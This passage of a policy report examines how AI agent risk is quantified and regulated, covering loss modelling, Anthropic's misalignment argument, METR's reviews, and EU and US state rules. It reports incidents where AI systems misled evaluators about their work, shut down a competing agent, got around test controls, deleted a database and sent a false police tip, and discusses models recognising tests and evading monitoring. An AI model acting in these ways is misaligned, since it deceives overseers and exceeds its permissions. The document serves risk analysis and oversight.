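Rare, severe losses cause a different problem, because they can make the average annual loss far higher than the loss in most years. If the company with 44 harmful events a year loses $10,000 in 999 out of 1,000 events and $100 million in the remaining one, its average loss is about $110,000 per event, or $4.8 million a year. But in about 96% of years no disaster happens, and the company loses only around $440,000.

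The company has about a 65% chance of going ten years without a disaster. If it did, the average loss in its records would be less than a tenth of the true average. If the chance of a disaster were one in 500 instead of one in 1,000, the expected yearly loss would almost double, but the company would have hardly any data to distinguish the two rates.

Murray and colleagues suggest modelling extreme losses separately and reporting the probability that losses exceed a certain amount. For this company, reporting a 4% yearly chance of losing at least $100 million is more useful than reporting an average loss of $4.8 million, because the company will almost never lose a sum close to the average. The 4% is still a guess if nobody has good evidence for the one-in-1,000 figure.

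### What ranges can and can't fix

A precise result can make guesses look like measurements. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal essay on estimates of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, calls for closely examining the assumptions and mathematics behind claims that seem precise. The accident model is open to this criticism, because "44 events a year" sounds exact even when nobody has measured half of the inputs.

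One reply is to give each input a range. Suppose the company is 90% confident that its figures for the violation rate and dangerous access are each right to within a factor of two, and that its figure for the share missed is right to within a factor of three. Combining all the low values gives about 4 events a year, and combining all the high values gives about 526. If the errors are independent, both extremes are unlikely. With each uncertainty treated as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the result extends either way by a factor of

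$$\exp\sqrt{(\ln 2)^2+(\ln 2)^2+(\ln 3)^2}\approx 4.4,$$

or from about 10 to 190 events a year. The average of this distribution is about 65, not 44, because the high values lie further from the middle than the low ones. A company that simply multiplied its best guesses would plan for a third too few events.

Sensitivity analysis tests how much the range would shrink if one input were known exactly. Knowing the share of violations missed would shrink it to between 16 and 117 events, while knowing the violation rate would shrink it only to between 12 and 161. The company would therefore learn more from planting violations to test its monitors than from another large study of how often its agents commit violations.

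Some conclusions hold even when the inputs are poor. Removing 90% of the dangerous access cuts harmful events by 90%, whether the company starts with 10 a year or 190, as long as it removes access evenly across tasks and nobody relaxes the reviews in response. Murray and colleagues also argue that publishing numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree, which is harder when one calls a risk "moderate" and another calls it "serious".

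But the ranges are often guesses too. In the ransomware study, an expert whose estimate was far from the group's average had good reason to give a wide range. Some experts did this consistently and others hardly at all. The correlation between an estimate's distance from the average and the width of its range varied from 0.8 down to 0.08, depending on the expert. If a company is too optimistic about every factor, the errors aren't independent, and the true value could lie well outside the calculated range.

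### How well can a company support a "low" rating?

AI companies already make judgements of this kind about much larger risks, usually in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes an argument about misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The argument consists of eight claims, one of which is that models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly.

One claim is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour in general and that Anthropic hasn't discovered. Another is that protections are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from such misalignment. If these phrases mean 5% and 60%, the chance that the misalignment exists and the protections would fail is 2%. If they mean 0.5% and 80%, the chance is 0.1%. Two readers could therefore accept both claims and reach estimates that differ by a factor of 20.

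The "very unlikely" claim also depends on how independent the evidence for it is. Anthropic cites four kinds: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an examination of how it trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Four checks that each had a 30% chance of missing a misaligned model would all miss it less than 1% of the time if they were independent, but up to 30% of the time if they shared a blind spot. One possible blind spot, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

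ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reports that Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, Claude Mythos 5 had misled evaluators about the quality of its work and shut down a competing agent.

METR checked the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring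 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This makes the "low" rating less durable than it sounds. When several factors are multiplied, one small factor can keep the result low even if the others are large or unknown. Here the small factor is the models' capability, which is increasing quickly. A rating that depended on well-tested safeguards would give more reassurance about the next model.

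The review was limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its feedback.

In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on a different risk, that AI could automate research and development. It agreed that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6, but found that Anthropic's February report did not establish that. The report relied partly on a small survey about model use, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

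In November, METR returned to the question with much more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought that those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so the public learned less from the extra access than METR did. Much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

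Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outside auditors can verify such claims yet, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results from alignment benchmarks, but training may only have taught the models to do well on them. An operator can count how often its agents delete the wrong files, but nobody has a comparable count of attempts to escape control, so any number used for those attempts in the formula would be a judgement.

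## What do laws and company policies require to be measured?

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to assess severe risks. These laws mostly let developers choose what to measure. The table shows how far the main rules for developers cover the five properties of a deployment that affect risk.

| Property | EU rules for general-purpose models | California, New York and Illinois |
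|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Listed as a possible source of risk | Not mentioned |
| Cost per success | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Fleet size | User numbers and scalability can count | Not mentioned |
| Access to tools | Can count, and tests must match expected use | Not mentioned |
| Identity and permissions | Covered indirectly, through access to systems and human oversight | Covered indirectly, through the developer's own use of its models |

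### How the EU decides which models are risky

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities". A model is presumed to have these if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. The Commission can also put a model in this class by deciding that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act.

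According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, those criteria include the "number of business and end users", the model's autonomy and scalability, and "the tools it has access to". The Commission says in its answers to common questions that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive".

These criteria probably make little difference for the leading models, which already exceed the training threshold. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, listed GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above it. The criteria matter more for smaller models that have millions of users or run in large fleets.

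The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI but left Article 51 unchanged. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments postpone the duties for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. High-risk systems include some used in employment and policing. The delay matters because these duties, which include keeping logs and providing human oversight, apply to the finished system and not just the model inside it.

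### What the Code of Practice adds

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of models with systemic risk can meet their duties. The Code is voluntary, but signing it makes compliance easier to show. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta said it would not sign.

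The safety chapter treats capabilities, propensities and affordances as separate sources of risk. Capabilities include hacking and long-term planning. Propensities include "lack of performance reliability". Affordances and related factors include access to tools, human oversight, the number of users, and scalability, such as the ability to run in parallel. Developers have to consider these sources when they identify risks, but they don't have to measure each one. For example, a developer could note that its agents are sometimes unreliable without measuring how often they fail.

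The Code is stricter about capability. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer must set measurable tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities", including at least one that the model hasn't reached. The developer may add propensities or risk estimates to the tiers. The final estimate of risk can be a word such as "moderate".

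The testing rules require the most beyond an ordinary benchmark score. Developers must use the best available elicitation methods, for example by adjusting test-time compute, the scaffold and the tools. Their elicitation must at least match what relevant attackers could achieve, and the test must match the model's expected use, with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". A hacking score measured with 2.5 million tokens would be hard to defend under this standard if attackers could easily pay for 50 million.

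The developer must explain to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, how it elicited each result. It must also supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples have only about a 5% chance of including a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs, but the AI Office can ask for more.

Under the Code, a developer must update its report if new tools or more computing per task seriously weaken its case that the risk is acceptable. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before release. It must also name the foreseeable conditions under which its case would no longer hold. These could include a cost threshold, such as a successful break-in costing less than $100, but the Code doesn't require one.

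The Code doesn't list cost as a source of risk, although cheaper attacks could count as "lowering the barriers to entry". It does include a budget in its description of outside attackers who might try to steal a model. Developers must plan for groups comparable to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in the Zero Energy test cost $168, so $1 million would pay for almost 6,000 simulated break-ins at that price. A definition based on staff and money will therefore understate what such a group can do as AI gets cheaper.

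Benchmark scores can also reduce a developer's duties under the Code. A developer can skip independent outside evaluation of a new model if the model scores no higher than an accepted one on suitable benchmarks, the developer foresees no materially different route to harm, and it knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. A model with the same scores at a thirteenth of the price would meet the benchmark condition. Whether it met the other two would depend on whether the developer treated price as relevant, and the Code's examples don't include price.

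### California, New York and Illinois

The three American laws share a template, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They cover models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations, and most duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The count includes later rounds of training but not the computation a model uses to perform a task, so giving a model a larger token budget never brings it under these laws.

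The table draws on the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). New York repealed and replaced the original 2025 version of its act before that version took effect.

| Requirement | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
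|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes, from January 2027 | Yes, from January 2028 |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Report of an imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Usually every three months | Usually every three months | Usually every three months |
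| Independent audit | No | No | Every year, from January 2028 |

Each framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The provisions on frameworks, incidents and audits don't require developers to determine how reliable an agent is, how much each successful task costs, how many copies run or which tools they use. The rules on internal use come closest to covering permissions, since they address the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". A developer would have trouble assessing that risk without knowing what the model can access, but the laws don't require developers to list a model's permissions.

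Such measures could still become part of the frameworks without a new law. Developers must explain how they incorporate industry standards and best practices, so they would find it hard to leave out a widely accepted standard for measuring reliability. New York's law also provides for further rules.

Illinois's audit has a similar limit. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and followed its own framework, and can see material that the public version leaves out. If the framework commits the developer to testing agents with the tools customers use, the auditor can check that it did so. Otherwise, the developer can pass the audit without running that test.

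The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out harm that builds up across a fleet of agents. It requires a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property losses. If a fleet caused 200,000 separate losses of $10,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion, but none would qualify.

### Would companies have had to report the recent incidents?

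Most of the incidents of 2025 and 2026 would probably not count as critical safety incidents under the state laws. A loss of control counts only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm. A model deceiving its developer can also count, but only if the deception undermines controls or monitoring in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. Replit's deleted database and Claude's false police tip meet neither condition.

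The attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify. OpenAI's agents got around the controls on their test, but a report would be mandatory only if they had deceived OpenAI and clearly increased catastrophic risk. The October 2026 theft from Binance far exceeded $1 billion, but the definition would probably exclude it because people appear to have directed the attack.

The Code covers more incidents and gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once they know that their model was involved. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion, so the report would have been due by 25 July.

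Reporting deadlines start only when a company learns of an incident, so none would have shortened the 72 days that the false police tip went undiscovered. A company with poor monitoring may therefore have less to report than one that monitors carefully.

The reports also won't provide a rate of harm. California's form requires the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, but not the number of runs in which the same thing could have happened. The Code calls for patterns connected to an incident, including data on near misses, which would help more.

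### Company thresholds

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each signed the Code, which commits them to tiers based on capability. For example, OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra reaches the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity because, "with the right tools and access", it can discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of hardened targets and work out its own attacks on them, with no need for step-by-step human direction.

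This description covers what the model could do with suitable tools, not which tools customers have given it. It also leaves out cost. If a break-in costs $429 with one model and $168 with another, both models could receive the same rating, although an attacker with a fixed budget could make two and a half times as many attempts with the cheaper one.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* also considers the model's behaviour and the company's safeguards, although METR's reviewers accepted the report's "low" rating for misalignment risk mainly because of the model's limited capability.

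OpenAI has published unusually detailed evidence about use, including its simulation of more than 54,000 staff tasks. OpenAI says it monitors the full record of the model's internal work, including its reasoning, and that new models must pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them. Its safety overview doesn't list the internal systems GPT-6 Astra can reach. Readers can therefore learn how often the model did something seriously wrong in the simulation, but not how much damage it could have done with its real permissions.

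McFadyen and colleagues found that companies report token budgets less consistently. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies' reporting with the Code's standard. It found some reports of flexible token limits in hacking tests and of pass@5 in weapons-related tests. All eight models date from 2025, so the comparison is weak evidence of current practice.

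### What only the deployer knows

Even a model developer that wanted to report everything would lack some of the facts, because another organisation often builds the agent and connects it to live systems.

| Property | What the developer can measure | What the deploying organisation knows |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Success rates on test tasks | Which results were wrong in its own work |
| Cost | Tokens and price per run | The cost of checking results and repairing damage |
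| Fleet size | Use of its own service | Copies that it runs on its own machines |
| Access to tools | Calls that pass through its service | What each call did to a live system |
| Identity and permissions | Whatever the model's inputs and outputs reveal | Which accounts the agent uses and what they can reach |

The Code allows for this gap by requiring developers to describe how their model fits into larger systems only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information". Anthropic had the same problem when it tried to count its customers' irreversible tool calls. Data that seemed permanently deleted might have been backed up, and an edit that seemed harmless might have triggered an automatic payment.

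Multiplying the developer's violation rate by the company's own figures can greatly underestimate the number of harmful events. In the earlier accident example, this method gave less than a tenth of the true number because violations were more common and harder to catch in the tasks with dangerous access. Discovering this requires matching violations with permissions task by task, but the two records may belong to different companies.

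The Digital Omnibus makes this easier when the same provider develops both a general-purpose model and the AI system built on it. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that the AI Office now has sole responsibility for overseeing such systems, so one regulator can examine the model and the system together. If a bank builds its own agent on another company's model, the information remains divided.

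The Code encourages developers to share information with the companies that build on their models. For example, a developer could send its monitor's alerts to a customer, which would compare them with a record of the agent's permissions, such as AgentRiskBOM. The customer could then report only totals, without revealing its accounts to the developer.

### Should companies have to publish more?

Under the Code, the AI Office receives a full report on each model, but the public gets a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. CSET criticises this restriction because it limits outside scrutiny of companies that set their own level of acceptable risk. Limited publication also disadvantages customers, who need the developer's failure rates to estimate their own risk.

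A developer normally already knows the token budget, scaffold and number of runs for a test it has completed, so adding them to a report takes almost no extra work. Cost is therefore a weak argument against requiring developers to report these details, though it is a strong one against requiring new measurements, because measuring rare behaviour can take millions of tests.

Confidentiality is a more serious problem. All three state laws let developers remove trade secrets and security information from published documents, although developers generally have to describe what kind of information they removed and why. These redactions protect legitimate secrets but can also remove the most useful evidence, as happened with METR's review of automated research at Anthropic. Giving regulators or auditors access helps only if they have the skill and time to examine what they receive.

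Disclosure could also help attackers, depending on which measurements are published. Publishing the cost of a successful break-in reveals little that criminals couldn't learn by running the model themselves. A list of the violations that a monitor misses would be much more useful to them, and a record of a company's agents' permissions would show them which accounts to steal. It makes sense to publish costs and test conditions, but to give the sensitive details only to regulators and publish averages instead.

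The penalties for false statements may discourage companies from publishing numbers. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, but a failure rate of 0.01% is easier to prove wrong than a claim that the risk is "low". Requiring companies to publish a range and describe the test would make it harder for them to use vague words instead.

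Starting in 2027, California must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it reviews. New York must do the same from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. The definition of such incidents is narrow, so these summaries will probably include few of the cases in which agents delete files, leak passwords or make unauthorised purchases in ordinary use.
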